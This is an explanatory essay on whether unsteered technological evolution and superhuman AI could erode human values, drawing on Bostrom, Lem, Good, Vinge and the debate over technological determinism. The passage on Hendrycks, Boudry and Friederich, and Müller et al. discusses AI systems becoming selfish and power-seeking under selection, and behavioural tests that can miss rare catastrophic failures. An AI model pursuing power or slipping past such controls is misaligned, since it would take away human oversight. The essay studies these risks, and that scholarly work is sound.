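# Unsteered Technological Evolution, Superhuman Intelligence and the Preservation of Human Values

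## The claim and the terms it depends on

Technological evolution is change in technology through variation, copying and selection, whether or not anyone intends the overall result. Since the 1950s a number of mathematicians, novelists and philosophers have joined this idea to another, that people will one day build machines more intelligent than themselves. From the two together they have drawn a worry about the long-run future: it may contain little or nothing of what human beings now care about. Their versions differ in emphasis, but the common core is this:

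1. No one steers technological development as a whole.
2. If that development continues, it produces intelligences far beyond the human.
3. Human beings can neither foresee nor understand what such intelligences will do.
4. Nothing in the process favours what human beings now value.

So the future, left alone, will be strange to people now living, and it may lack what they care about.

The conclusion is worded with "may" because premise 4 is only that there is no bias towards present values, which is weaker than a bias against them. Anyone who wants to conclude "will lack" has to argue separately for the stronger premise. The philosopher Nick Bostrom goes no further than the weaker one. In *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004), he tries to undermine confidence that evolution will keep improving things, and states explicitly that he does not predict the opposite.

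Premises 1 and 4 can also explain a good deal in cases that involve no machines. In *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, Guive Assadi uses the rise of agriculture as his example. Farming produced more food from a given area than hunting and gathering did, so farming societies grew larger and tended to win fights with foragers over land. Over thousands of years the foragers moved away, died or took up farming. Early farmers were hungrier and sicker than foragers, and Assadi thinks most people would have refused the change if anyone had been able to offer them the choice, but no one was. He uses the term *evolutionary future* for a future that competition drives in a direction almost no one would have chosen. By this definition, an evolutionary future could still be worth having.

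### The terms

Foraging declined through *selection*. Types that multiply by copying differ in how many copies they leave, and those that leave more become a larger share of the population. The advantage can be small. Suppose 1 per cent of groups follow some practice, and their numbers grow 1 per cent faster per generation than everyone else's. The ratio of followers to the rest is multiplied by 1.01 each generation, so it rises from 1 to 99 to 1 to 1 after about 460 generations. After another 460, the practice has 99 per cent of the population. This can happen without anyone wanting it or even noticing it. At twenty-five years a generation, the first 460 generations take more than eleven thousand years. Minds that run as software could multiply much faster. Bostrom (2009), in *The Future of Humanity*, puts the time needed to copy one at perhaps minutes or hours, and at one hour per generation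 the same 460 generations take nineteen days.

*Fitness* is how well a type of agent, practice or organisation spreads relative to its rivals in a given environment. A fitter type is not necessarily better. Bostrom points out that if a plague killed every mammal, the pathogen would have proved fitter, but the outcome would not be good. Fitness also depends partly on laws, institutions and other people's attitudes, so anyone who could set these conditions for the whole world could change which types are fit.

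A *singleton* is Bostrom's term for a world order with one decision-making power at the top. His examples are a democratic world government, a world dictatorship, a stable alliance of leading powers, an overwhelmingly powerful machine, and even a shared moral code that provides for its own enforcement. No singleton exists today, which is a large part of what premise 1 means.

A *superintelligence* is an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all domains, so a chess program does not qualify, however well it plays. Bostrom includes strategic thinking, scientific analysis and technological creativity among these domains. Technological creativity matters especially to the argument because designing better machines requires it.

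An *existential risk* is the risk of a disaster that either wipes out the intelligent life that began on Earth or permanently and drastically reduces its potential for desirable development. The second half of the definition matters most here, because even a rich and technically brilliant civilisation could count as an existential disaster if it had closed off everything that would have made it worth having. Assadi uses *value erosion* for the case in which competitive pressure causes the damage, and he leaves open whether an evolutionary future would be bad enough to qualify. Bostrom prefers "technological development" to "progress" as a name for the growth of technical capability, because "progress" implies that things get better, and whether they must is the question being examined.

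### What kind of claim each premise is

Premise 1 is the empirical claim that, although firms, laboratories and ministries make choices, no person or body chooses their combined result. It could be true in 2026 and false in 2100.

Premise 2 is also empirical, but it is conditional. If all research stopped for good, it could still be true, but nothing would follow from it. Bostrom generalises it as the Technological Completion Conjecture, which holds that unless scientific and technological effort effectively ceases, every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide will eventually arrive, one way or another. He allows that this could be false, because some capability might be physically possible but too hard to reach with any amount of work, or might depend on a technology that researchers could develop but never do.

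Premise 3 is partly empirical and partly conceptual. We can measure how well people forecast from their track record. But evidence can't bear on the premise until someone explains what it would mean for an outcome to be beyond human understanding, rather than just unknown so far.

Premise 4 is also an empirical claim, even though it mentions values. An observer who shared no human values could test it by listing what people care about and checking whether those traits help their bearers spread.

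The past is the obvious evidence against premise 4. Evolution began with unconscious life and produced creatures with minds and language, and the last few centuries have brought longer lives, more knowledge and more wealth. Bostrom calls the inference from this record to a good future the "Panglossian view" and gives two replies to it. First, the record may be luck. Suppose that on 99.9 per cent of the planets where life arose, it died out before intelligent beings evolved. Those on the remaining planets would still look back on an unbroken run of success, as people on Earth do, so the run is no evidence that success was likely. Second, even if past progress was inevitable, it does not guarantee that the future will be good.

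The first reply applies only to the long development of intelligent observers. Observers already existed in 1700, so their existence did not depend on the improvements since then. Those improvements still count as evidence, and they have to be answered by the second reply, that the conditions that rewarded them may not last.

None of the four premises is a value judgement, and the argument needs one to support any recommendation.

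### Where the argument comes from

The oldest part of the claim comes second-hand, from *John von Neumann 1903-1957*, Stanisław Ulam's 1958 obituary of his fellow mathematician. Ulam recalled a conversation about the ever faster progress of technology, which seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity" beyond which human affairs could not go on as people knew them. In the sentence before, he quoted von Neumann's fear that civilisation might stop caring about abstract science: "The interests of humanity may change". The passage therefore mentions both acceleration and changing values, but not superhuman machines. The Polish novelist Stanisław Lem supplied premise 1 in *Summa Technologiae* (1964). He wrote that the direction in which a great technology pushes humanity is not the subject of "anyone's conscious intention", and noted that none of the discoverers of atomic energy aimed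 to destroy life on Earth, though their work made it possible. He built the book around a comparison between technical and biological evolution.

A year later, the statistician I. J. Good (1965) gave premise 2 its classic form in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. He imagined a machine that far surpasses any person, however clever, in every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so the machine could design a better machine than people can, that one could design a better one still, and the resulting "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. The first such machine would be the last invention people ever need to make, provided that it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control", a proviso that Vinge (1993) quotes in full in *Technological Singularity*. Good opens by claiming that human survival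 depends on building the machine early, so he did not mean this as a warning against building it. He asked of the machines that would follow, "who am I to guess what principles they will devise?", which is an early form of premise 3.

Good's reasoning shows that each machine could improve on the last, but not that the improvements would come quickly. Bostrom sets out the sceptic's objection that designers make the easiest improvements first, and that there is an explosion only if intelligence grows faster than the difficulty of the next step. If the first redesign takes a year and each later one takes half as long as the one before, ten redesigns take just under two years. If each later one instead takes 50% longer than the one before, ten redesigns take about 113 years. The feedback loop is present in both cases, and we can find out which is closer to the truth only by measuring real research.

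Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, added the role of competition, arguing that every advance in automation brings such an economic and military advantage that governments that banned it would only ensure that someone else got it first. He thought the process would end in minds that differed from human ones in kind as well as speed, so existing models of the world would fail at that point, which he called the Singularity. In 2004, Bostrom applied selection to the advanced minds themselves, describing scenarios in which intelligence and complexity keep rising while consciousness or enjoyment disappears because it gives no competitive advantage.

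Good thought it more probable than not that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century, and he was wrong. Vinge said he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030, and in December 2026 that window is still open. No existing system fits the definition of superintelligence, but AI has quickly come closer to it. AI systems now write software, prove mathematical theorems and help with the research that produces their successors. Good's feedback loop depends on AI doing this kind of research, though the fact that AI helps does not show that each step is coming faster than the one before. Good's mistake is a reason to distrust any predicted date, but the work that premise 2 describes is already under way.

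### The same premises, opposite conclusions

Suppose all four premises are true. Should anyone try to keep present human values alive?

One answer treats the premises as a reason to act. If no one is steering the process and it has no tendency to favour what people care about, those things will last only by luck or by effort, so someone should start steering. Bostrom reasons this way. He argues that if the default course turns out to be bad, the only way to avoid it is to take control of evolution, and that only a singleton could do so. He grants that a singleton carries the risk of an oppressive regime that is both global and permanent.

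The other answer starts from the same premises but gives up on preserving present human values. If no one steers technological evolution, resisting it looks futile. If people cannot understand the outcome, they are in a poor position to call it worse. And if the process never favoured any particular set of values, the present set is one stage among many, with no better claim to permanence than the foragers' way of life had. Lem leans towards this answer, at least as his translator reads him. In *Evolution is not all that*, Zylinska (2013) writes that he saw the human being as the last relic of nature, which technology is already transforming beyond recognition, and that he did not mourn the change.

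Some arguments for leaving technological evolution unsteered are easy to dismiss. Bostrom considers the idea that fitter agents must be worthier owners of the world's resources, but the plague is a clear counterexample, being fit without being worthy. He answers the claim that nothing can be done by saying that no fundamental principle prevents people from intervening in their own evolution. This is true, though it leaves open whether they will manage it. Neither reply addresses a third argument, that our successors might have values as good as ours or better, for reasons unrelated to their having outcompeted us.

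In the talk *Can goodness compete?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2025) describes agents who do not mind what their "mind children" will value. These agents may have an edge over agents who do mind, because they do not use resources to guard against *value drift*, the gradual change in what a lineage of minds cares about. Competition could therefore spread the attitude of letting go whether or not it is right, so its popularity in some later century would not be an argument for it.

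The two camps disagree about a fifth premise, which is evaluative. Those who would preserve human values must assume that at least some of what people now value is worth keeping even if their successors would disagree. Those who would let these values go must assume either that values have no claim on anyone but the creatures who hold them, or that the successors' values will be good enough. In its strongest form, premise 3 is a problem for both camps, because if nobody can understand what the later minds will do, nobody can say whether their world lacks something valuable or has found something better.

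## What it means for technology to evolve by itself

"Self-directed" technological evolution may mean any of three things. *Unsteered development*, which premise 1 describes, is development whose overall direction no one chooses. *Self-improving technology* designs or improves its own successors. *Deliberate steering* means that humanity directs its own evolution by choosing the direction of development together and being able to enforce that choice.

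Technological development is unsteered to the extent that nobody deliberately directs it. Technology can improve itself whether or not people steer it, so the fact that AI models help to build their successors does not settle whether anyone is steering. If a dozen rival laboratories use their machines to design better ones, and nobody decides what the laboratories collectively produce, the technology is improving itself and its development is unsteered. If a world authority let machines design their successors but set the specification and could halt the work, people would be steering the development of a self-improving technology. Development can also be unsteered without self-improving technology, as it was when farming spread.

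In *Summa Technologiae*, Lem argues that technological development is unsteered, and he expects machines to become cleverer than their builders and people eventually to redesign their own bodies. Majewski (2018), in *Between an Animal and a Machine*, treats this redesign as central to the book, which he reads as a utopian project of "autoevolution", a move from haphazard biological evolution to planned control of human biology. Lem also asks whether a civilisation could ever choose its path as a person can. He thinks it would first have to meet its needs for food, clothing, transport and health so thoroughly that people noticed them no more than air.

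### Lem's two evolutions

Lem's chapter "Two Evolutions" describes the rise and decline of a species in terms that fit machines equally well. A new form starts out small, clumsy and similar to what came before. The first amphibians looked like fish, and the first car looked like a coach without its shaft. When conditions change in its favour, the new form spreads and splits into specialised varieties, as the car did into buses, trucks, bulldozers and tanks. A threatened form often grows huge before it disappears, as did the last zeppelins of the 1930s, which Lem compares to giant dinosaurs. Other threatened forms find new niches, as radio did with pocket sets after television arrived.

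He also finds parallels among features with no obvious function, comparing the chrome that fashion gave cars to the tail that mate choice gave the peacock. He likens aerodynamic cigarette lighters to harmless insects that look like dangerous ones, though he concedes that the resemblance protects the insect and gives the lighter no comparable benefit.

These are similarities between histories, and similar histories can have different causes. Lem never quite decides how closely the two processes are related. *Indecision and Splendid Excess* (2013), an article on the book's analogies, argues that his ambivalence is a strength.

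The differences Lem lists between biological and technological evolution are more informative. In biological evolution every change has to be useful immediately, because nothing can take a faulty organism out of service and redesign it, as engineers can with a machine. Engineers can also choose almost any material and abandon one technology for another, whereas all known life is built from cells. And they can work from theory, though for most of history they had little of it and proceeded largely by trial and error. The steam engine, for example, came before thermodynamics. Lem thought trial and error had almost reached its limit, because persistence and intuition can produce a dynamo but not an atomic reactor. On his account, then, technological evolution becomes less like biological evolution as theory improves.

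The last difference is moral. Lem calls biological evolution "beyond all doubt an amoral process" but says this isn't true of technological evolution. A passage from later in the book, quoted in Konior's *Existential Technologies*, supplies a reason. Anyone who understands the consequences of a decision and has the power to make it is responsible for it, and evolution never had that responsibility. Yet Lem also writes of "amoral technology", which only provides the means, while credit and blame belong to the people who use them. The two remarks are compatible if the first is about human activity and the second about devices. He complicates both by adding that technology also changes people's moral views. Unsteered development makes responsibility even harder to assign, because someone may be responsible for each step without anyone being responsible for the combined result.

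### The intelligence amplifier

Lem took the idea of an intelligence amplifier from W. Ross Ashby, a pioneer of cybernetics, the study of control and communication in machines and living things. The amplifier would multiply a person's intelligence as a crane multiplies a worker's strength. Multiplying an IQ of 100 by a hundred would give 10,000, but this number only illustrates how ambitious the idea is, because IQ tests can't measure such a score.

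The builder has to make something cleverer than himself, but any program he wrote out in full would already set the limits of the machine's intelligence. Lem's solution is to proceed without a complete theory. Someone who jumps a ditch does not work out the mechanics first; his brain handles them in a way he could not write down. The builder could likewise treat the amplifier as a "black box" and judge it by its results. As a small precedent, Lem describes experimenters who fed powdered iron to single-celled organisms called ciliates and then influenced their movements with a magnetic field. The experimenters had a system with inputs and outputs, made of parts that none of them could have designed.

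In *Stanislaw Lem foresaw how machine intelligence would develop*, Brown (2026) credits Lem with anticipating deep learning, partly because Lem saw promise in perceptrons, early artificial neural networks that learned to recognise images. The resemblance is real, because developers train current models to give good answers without specifying how the models should reach them. Brown also says that Lem expected people to evolve machine intelligence instead of designing it. This needs qualifying, because in the black-box chapter Lem rejects the idea of rerunning evolution in machines, which he thought would take at least hundreds of thousands of years.

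Stanisław Lem imagined a series of amplifiers between people and nature, each more powerful than the one before. Through them, people would control properties of matter that the human mind cannot grasp. He thought people would need this help because science was growing faster than the supply of scientists and would sooner or later hit an "information barrier". In Nautilus' *The Book No One Read* (2014), Lee Billings describes the paradox that people must hand over agency to minds far more powerful than their own to keep control of their fate.

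Lem therefore wanted self-improving technology to make deliberate steering possible. He added that "cleverer" does not yet mean "rebellious", but he saw a problem even with obedient machines. If a black box runs a steelworks, no one can find out from it whom its decisions will harm. If its builders make it account for the workers' interests, it becomes a different machine and produces less efficiently. The owners can choose the goal and check the output, but they can't inspect the reasoning in between.

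### What a process needs in order to count

To find out whether technology literally evolves, we need a definition that does not depend on resemblance. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Selection* gives several, including one that the biologist Richard Lewontin published in 1978. It has three conditions:

1. *Variation.* Individuals differ from one another.
2. *Inheritance.* On average, offspring resemble their parents more than they resemble other individuals.
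3. *Differential success.* Different variants leave different numbers of offspring.

The conditions can be met without genes or random mutation, and they can be met when minds are involved. The copying can be inexact, since a resemblance across generations is enough.

Even so, the conditions have exceptions. The encyclopedia reports the philosopher Samir Okasha's objection that inheritance and differential success can both be present without producing any change. This happens if the parents with the most offspring are the ones whose offspring don't resemble them. Similarly, a best-selling tool has no influence on later tools if its makers design each year's model from scratch. The conditions also miss some cases. If one variant reproduces twice as fast as another, it will spread even though each individual of that variant leaves no more offspring than one of the other. Designs that firms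 can revise every six months have this advantage over designs that take a year to revise.

A formula called the Price equation separates selection from the other sources of change:

w̄ Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) + E(w Δz)

Here z is some measurable trait, w is the number of copies an individual leaves, Δz is the difference in z between the copies and their original, and a bar means an average. The covariance term is the effect of some variants leaving more copies than others. The last term is the effect of copies differing from their originals.

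Suppose half the workshops in a trade use a drill bit that lasts 100 hours and the other half use one that lasts 120, so the average is 110. Over the next year, more workshops copy the better bit and its share rises to 60 per cent, which raises the average to 112. If engineers also make every bit last five hours longer as they copy it, the average becomes 117. The seven-hour gain can then be split into two hours from selection and five from redesign.

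### A tool and an AI model

Tools meet all three conditions in real industries too. Firms copy drawings, buy one another's products and hire one another's staff. Designs vary because engineers alter them, on purpose or by mistake. Buyers, costs, accidents and bankruptcies determine which designs survive. *Les représentations génétiques d'objets* describes French cars of the 1970s this way. Designers borrowed from the best existing cars and tried to combine their strengths. The Renault 5 of 1972 succeeded and the Renault 14 soon disappeared, without any central authority deciding between them.

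*Analytical Investigation of Innovation Dynamics Considering Stochasticity in the Evaluation of Fitness* models an industry in which firms imitate each other's technologies and invent new ones. Imitation acts as selection, and inventions are random changes that may make a technology better or worse. With imitation alone, every firm ends up with the best technology that existed at the start, and improvement stops. With both imitation and invention, average fitness keeps rising, at a speed proportional to the variance in fitness among the technologies in use. The model shows that an industry could keep improving even if inventors couldn't tell in advance which changes would be improvements, but it assumes this about inventors and so can't show that it is true of real ones.

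The second case is AI development in which existing models help to build the next generation. Developers provide inheritance by reusing code, training data and methods from earlier models, and variation by changing the size of the model, the data and the training procedure. Test scores, running costs, customers and the laboratory's own reviews then produce differential success by determining which approaches survive into the next generation.

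The philosophers Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine?*, accept that AI development can meet Lewontin's minimal definition, but they think it is a marginal case of Darwinian evolution. In standard cases, traits pass from a few parents to their offspring, mostly with small changes, whereas AI developers borrow ideas from their rivals and may replace a whole design at once. Lineages mix in other technologies too, and *Modelling the Evolution of Programming Languages* (2015) concludes that networks represent technological innovation better than family trees do.

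A less Darwinian process may well be faster. According to a press release from the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, AI systems could pass on acquired traits and improve by design instead of relying on chance mutations.

### The objection from foresight

Critics of the comparison with biological evolution say that "evolution" is a misleading name for a long series of intelligent decisions. A mutation occurs whether or not the organism needs it, while an engineer changes a part to fix a fault. Engineers can also take ideas from anywhere, as when they added cameras and maps to telephones.

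*Foresight in cultural evolution* replies that such critics confuse foresight with clairvoyance, and that ordinary foresight is consistent with Darwinian evolution. Lewontin's conditions support this reply because they don't specify where variants come from. *A continuum of mindfulness* (2006) adds that evolution in both culture and biology ranges from intelligent to entirely mindless. In the drill-bit example, foresight accounts for the five hours of redesign, but the results still undergo selection.

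What the designers foresee also matters. Suppose a firm buys a machine that needs no skilled operator, correctly expecting to pay lower wages. Its competitors do the same, and they are right too. Twenty years later nobody can do the skilled work by hand, though no firm set out to end the craft. Konior recalls the sociologist Max Weber's example of Protestants who saved money to renounce luxury and so helped create the conditions for consumer capitalism.

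Better foresight alone would not solve this problem. Suppose every firm sees that the craft will die out, and regrets it. Each still saves money by buying the machine, and no firm can keep the craft alive by refusing on its own. The firms lack a way to decide together and hold one another to the decision. So even when designers have foresight, the overall result can still be one that no one chose. This need not happen every time, since people who see trouble coming sometimes do reach an agreement.

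The objection does succeed against a more ambitious use of the analogy, Dan Hendrycks's argument that natural selection would make advanced AI systems selfish and hungry for power. Boudry and Friederich reply to him that AI developers are more like animal breeders, who can select for docility. In *Evolvable AI*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry similarly distinguish "breeder" scenarios, in which people set the criteria and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises from an open environment. Both sides agree that uncontrolled evolution of AI would be dangerous, but they disagree about how near it is and how safe breeding would be in the meantime.

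Müller and colleagues argue in their *Reply to Boudry* (2026) that breeding can go wrong too, because breeders of complex systems can only test how the systems behave, and tests may miss rare catastrophic failures. A fault that appears once in 100,000 uses will escape a test of 10,000 uses about nine times in ten. In *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, Rana and Singh (2026) argue that regulators cannot act on the distinction between breeders and ecosystems until someone turns it into measurable thresholds.

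Breeding also differs from deliberate steering. A dozen laboratories might each have complete control over their own models while none controlled what they produced together. Centralised human control over the reproduction of AI systems, as recommended in the HUN-REN release, would amount to steering.

### Neither progress nor a goal

Predictions that machines will succeed humanity go back at least to the novelist Samuel Butler in 1863. Boudry and Friederich note that many of the early ones relied on an outdated idea of evolution as a climb towards perfection, with machines as the next step up. Lewontin's conditions don't imply such a climb. Selection can even prevent change. If each of two types does better when it is the rarer one, the population settles into a stable mixture of both. Selection can also produce cycles. If design A displaces B, B displaces C, and C displaces A, the fitter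 design wins each time, but the industry returns to its original design after three replacements.

Evolution also loses good solutions. Lem points out that humans cannot regrow limbs as some amphibians can, or keep renewing their teeth as rodents do. And a successful design may stop being fit without changing. *The mathematical structure of innovation* (2019) explains that new technologies become components of later ones and so change the environment in which all of them compete.

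Technology can evolve in a direction without having a goal. Lem traces its development from mechanics through heat engines to electricity, and from simple devices to complex ones, and he suspects that civilisations elsewhere would have followed much the same route. He calls this kind of development "progress", in quotation marks, and defines it as a growing ability to stay stable when disturbed. By that definition, a society could progress while losing much of what its members had wanted stability for.

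## Whether the course of technology is fixed or chosen

Lem suspected that civilisations elsewhere would have followed much the same technological route as ours. If he was right, people may never have had much choice about it. *Technological determinism* is the view that the technologies that arise, and their effects on societies, are largely fixed regardless of what people choose. Determinists accept premise 1, that no one steers technological development as a whole, and add that no one could.

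Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025), in *The future of AI is already written*, defend a blunt version of this view. The three founded Mechanize, a company that aims to automate the entire economy. They compare humanity to a stream running down into a valley, rather than to a ship's captain who can choose a destination. In their comparison, barriers can delay the water but can't keep it from reaching the valley floor.

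### The argument step by step

Their reasoning has five steps:

1. Technologies depend on earlier technologies, in an order that nobody designed. No one could invent the telescope before learning to grind lenses.
2. Once the prerequisites exist, the invention soon follows, and often several people make it independently.
3. Societies with no contact arrive at the same basic technologies, which suggests that there is often only one efficient way to solve a problem.
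4. Bans fail when a technology gives a quick, overwhelming economic or military advantage that nothing else provides.
5. AI that can do whole jobs without human help gives such an advantage, so someone will build it.

They illustrate the last step with cleaning. A person with a better vacuum cleaner still has to be in the room, whereas a factory could make a thousand robots to clean a thousand rooms at once. They conclude that people can only hasten full automation or wait for others to achieve it. But if anyone can hasten it, its date is not fixed, so some of the future is open even by their own account.

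### Ripe inventions

Dependence rules out some sequences but leaves many open. Suppose ten inventions all need electricity but not one another. Electricity must come first, but the ten can then arrive in 3,628,800 different orders. In computer security, it matters a good deal to potential victims whether tools for attack or tools for defence come first, and Luke Drago argues in *Technocalvinism*, a reply to the Mechanize essay, that no law of nature puts the tools for attack first.

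The evidence for the second step is better. Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France independently discovered the same process for smelting aluminium in 1886. On 14 February 1876, lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for almost identical telephones. Hans von Ohain in Germany reportedly first ran his jet engine in March 1937, and Frank Whittle in Britain ran his a month later. Barnett and colleagues quote the sociologist Robert K. Merton, who thought multiple discovery was the normal pattern in science and that discoveries made only once were the ones that needed explaining.

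We should expect multiples, in which several people independently make the same invention, whenever many people work on a problem that has become solvable. Suppose 20 teams are pursuing an invention, and each has an independent 10 per cent chance of success in any year. The chance that at least one succeeds in the first year is 88 per cent, and the chance that two or more do is 61 per cent. If the most famous team had never existed, the chance of at least one success in that year would still be 86 per cent. Multiples are therefore good evidence that no single inventor was indispensable.

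Double inventions are much weaker evidence that the date of an invention was fixed. If only two teams are at work, the chance that either succeeds in a given year falls to 19 per cent, and the average wait rises from just over one year to more than five. Governments and investors influence how many teams there are. Double inventions also do not determine how people will use the technology, since a jet engine can power a bomber or an airliner.

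The list of multiples also leaves out inventions that were possible for centuries but that nobody thought of. Drago describes a case that comes close, in which Greek craftsmen built a mechanical computer for tracking the heavens in the second century BC, and nobody made machines of similar complexity again until at least the fourteenth century AD.

Barnett and colleagues apply the idea of ripeness to language models. They infer from the chip-maker Nvidia's revenue that enough computing power to train a model like GPT-4 first became available around 2020. OpenAI trained GPT-4 about two years later, in 2022. Drago answers that this speed depended on choices. Google published the design these models are based on, although secrecy would have been more profitable, and OpenAI began as a non-profit funded by donations. He thinks such choices brought general AI decades closer.

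"Decades" is probably an overestimate. In a February 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, the political scientist Allan Dafoe, then director of frontier safety and governance at Google DeepMind, noted that the main ideas behind neural networks came long before computers were cheap enough to exploit them. Once computing is cheap, any doctoral student can test such ideas, so the discovery is unlikely to come much later. On this view, cheap computing determined roughly when language models would appear, and the choices Drago lists affected the exact timing.

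### What the Aztecs did without

For the third step, Barnett and colleagues compare the Aztecs with the Spaniards who arrived in 1519. The two societies had developed separately for more than 10,000 years, yet both had irrigated fields, cities laid out on grids, the number zero, currency, tax officials and professional armies.

This comparison is selective. To measure convergence, we would have to count the differences between the two societies' technologies as well as the matches. The Spaniards had ocean-going ships, steel and guns, and the Aztecs had none of them. Drago adds the wheel, which Barnett and colleagues include among the inventions that separate civilisations made independently. The Aztecs put wheels on children's toys but did not use them for transport. The usual explanation is that they had no suitable draught animals, but Drago replies that people can push handcarts, and that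 the Incas had llamas but used them as pack animals. He also notes that people in large parts of Africa, Asia and the Americas organised themselves without ever developing a bureaucratic state.

A determinist can answer that carts and states eventually reached all these places. Drago calls this answer unfalsifiable, and without a time limit it is. It also doesn't show that every society would invent a useful technology. Mexico got its carts from the people who conquered it, which is evidence that such a technology spreads by force and imitation once someone has it.

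### What bans have achieved

Two technologies look like counterexamples to the fourth step. The United States nearly gave up building nuclear power stations, and no country has gone ahead with human cloning. Barnett and colleagues argue that nuclear power was easy to give up because coal, oil, gas and hydroelectric dams do the same job at a similar cost. Cloning, they argue, has been feasible for only about one generation and would take many decades, perhaps centuries, to give anyone a competitive advantage.

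Both answers are reasonable, but they narrow the claim. If societies can refuse any technology that has a substitute or is slow to bring benefits, they can refuse many technologies. Whether a substitute exists is also partly a matter of choice. Drago points out that wind and solar power were once far too expensive to replace fossil fuels, and became competitive because governments and investors funded them while they were still uncompetitive.

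Barnett and colleagues consider nuclear weapons the real test of determinism, because nothing else comes close to their power. Many countries built and stockpiled them despite international efforts to stop their spread. This supports the claim that someone will build such a weapon, but the rest of the record gives determinism less support. Most countries have never built one, the world's stockpile is far below its Cold War peak, and no one has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. The bomb may have been nearly inevitable once physicists understood fission, but the number built and their use were not.

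Their remaining examples are the attempts by Catholic monarchies to license printing, Britain's ban on exporting industrial machinery in the early nineteenth century, and American controls on strong encryption in the 1990s, which collapsed within five years. In each case, some governments restricted a technology that people elsewhere were free to use, and anyone could smuggle the text, drawing or program involved. These cases show that partial bans on easily copied things tend to fail. They are weaker evidence about an agreement among everyone capable of building a technology, because no such agreement existed.

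Drago also objects that the condition in the fourth step can become circular. A determinist can say afterwards that the advantage was decisive if a ban failed and not decisive if it held. Estimating the advantage before looking at whether the ban held avoids this. Barnett and colleagues stated in advance that AI's advantage would be very large, so their prediction can turn out wrong, though only if people hold back from AI for a long time.

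The inference from past bans to future ones also assumes that humanity's capacity to act together will not change. That capacity has changed before, and better forecasting or better ways of checking compliance could change it again. But the change would have to come soon enough, because an institution that takes a century to build cannot steer a technology that arrives in ten years.

### Competition as the deciding condition

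Dafoe's account, first published in 2015, starts from a disagreement among scholars. Some writers from the 1960s to the 1980s treated technology almost as an independent agent that carried people along. Later sociologists and historians, known as *constructivists*, studied particular inventions closely and found people with rival ideas making decisions. The shape of the bicycle, for example, was not settled in advance. Dafoe noticed that scholars who study particular events closely tend to find choice, while those who study centuries tend to find determinism. He thinks both can be right about what they study.

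Dafoe relies on competition to explain the long-run patterns. A well-known saying in the history of technology is that a new device only opens a door. Dafoe accepts this and adds that "it's military–economic competition that forces us through". A group may ignore a useful technology until a rival that adopted it grows strong enough to take the group's resources or force it to adopt the technology too. This need not involve war, because governments and firms can anticipate defeat and adapt beforehand.

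His main example is Japan. As he tells it, the Tokugawa rulers gathered the country's gunmakers in one place and paid them not to make guns, until the skill was lost. This lasted roughly 200 years. In 1853 Commodore Matthew Perry arrived with American steamships, demonstrated his cannon and promised to return with more ships. After fifteen years of upheaval, a new government set out to learn everything it could about Western industry.

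This case counts against Barnett and colleagues' claim that forgoing a technology of immediate military value is beyond human capabilities, since Japan did so for about eight generations. But Japan's choice depended on its being an island that no stronger power had yet made the effort to open, and once one did, Japan no longer had that choice. Dafoe gives a milder British example from the historian Thomas Hughes. Britain long kept small local electricity systems, which suited its ideas about local democracy, but switched to a national grid when they became too expensive.

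On Dafoe's account, technology nearly determines the outcome when it gives a real advantage and rivals can reach those who don't adopt it. Both conditions vary, and he observes that military competition has declined a lot in the modern era and that the world now shares much more of a common culture.

The account also helps to judge Drago's positive proposal, *differential technological development*, or speeding up safer technologies relative to more dangerous ones. Drago wants developers to favour AI that makes workers more productive over AI that replaces them, and he hopes that such tools will become cheaper with use, as solar panels did. He co-founded Workshop Labs, which builds such AI. Dafoe also thinks the general idea is very important, and gives the example of the seatbelt, which engineers could in principle have had ready before the first car. But he considers it difficult, because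 someone has to identify two viable routes, foresee where each leads, and push on the better one in a way that others would not have done anyway. Some of the effort may also be wasted. Researchers worried about safety developed methods for making AI models follow human preferences, but Dafoe suggests that the market might have produced the same methods without those researchers perhaps two years later.

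Choosing the safer route is hardest when it is also less competitive. Seatbelts are an easier case because they cost carmakers little. If firms that replace their workers can undercut firms that equip them, Drago's alternative must become cheaper quickly or it will be displaced, as local power stations were. He partly accepts this and warns that augmenting tools could lose their market once enough people have lost their jobs.

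### What "eventually" leaves open

Bostrom's Technological Completion Conjecture avoids most of these disputes because it concerns which capabilities people will eventually obtain. He argues that capabilities rarely stay neglected. As science advances, researchers may reach a neglected capability by an indirect route, or the direct route may become so easy that it takes very little effort. Suppose a technology would cost $10 billion to develop today and nobody wants to pay. If the cost falls by 5 per cent a year, it will reach $10 million after about 135 years, and some small group will probably develop the technology. If the cost falls by 20 per cent a year, this takes about 31 years.

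Bostrom allows that the conjecture does not settle when, where or how quickly technologies arrive. If history ran again, the Industrial Revolution might happen at another time and place, or there might be a slow trickle of invention instead. People might also obtain a capability and not use it, and the consequences may depend on the order in which technologies arrive and on the laws in force when they do. So someone could accept the whole conjecture and still think it worthwhile to delay a dangerous technology for 31 years, if there were something useful to do in the meantime.

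### Who gains from inevitability

Barnett and colleagues end their essay by inviting software engineers to apply for jobs. Drago thinks this explains why they make the argument, because skilled AI researchers are scarce and are easier to recruit if they believe the outcome will be the same whether they join or not. He adds that anyone who truly believed this would have no need to recruit.

James O'Sullivan, in his essay *The Politics Of Superintelligence* (December 2025), extends the charge to the whole industry. He describes a "manufacture of inevitability" in which executives announce that human-level AI is coming, investors and young researchers follow the prediction, governments delay regulation to avoid handicapping their own firms, and other kinds of AI research are underfunded. Those who own the laboratories gain wealth and authority from this. Dotson (2015) had already examined how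 people come to believe that certain technologies are unavoidable, and treated this belief as an obstacle to democratic control.

A claim can be true even if it profits the people who make it, and Drago has a company too. O'Sullivan's stronger objection is that a technology arrives partly because people expect it. If so, its arrival depends on what they believe. But one person acting alone can do little about it, since an investor who stops believing only leaves the opportunity to others. O'Sullivan also complains that human-level AI has been a couple of decades away since the middle of the twentieth century, but the progress of 2026 has made that argument much weaker. The alternatives he cites, union agreements on management by algorithm and Indigenous groups' control of their own data, are real choices about how people use AI, but they do not affect whether a laboratory trains a more powerful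 model.

### The pauses of 2026

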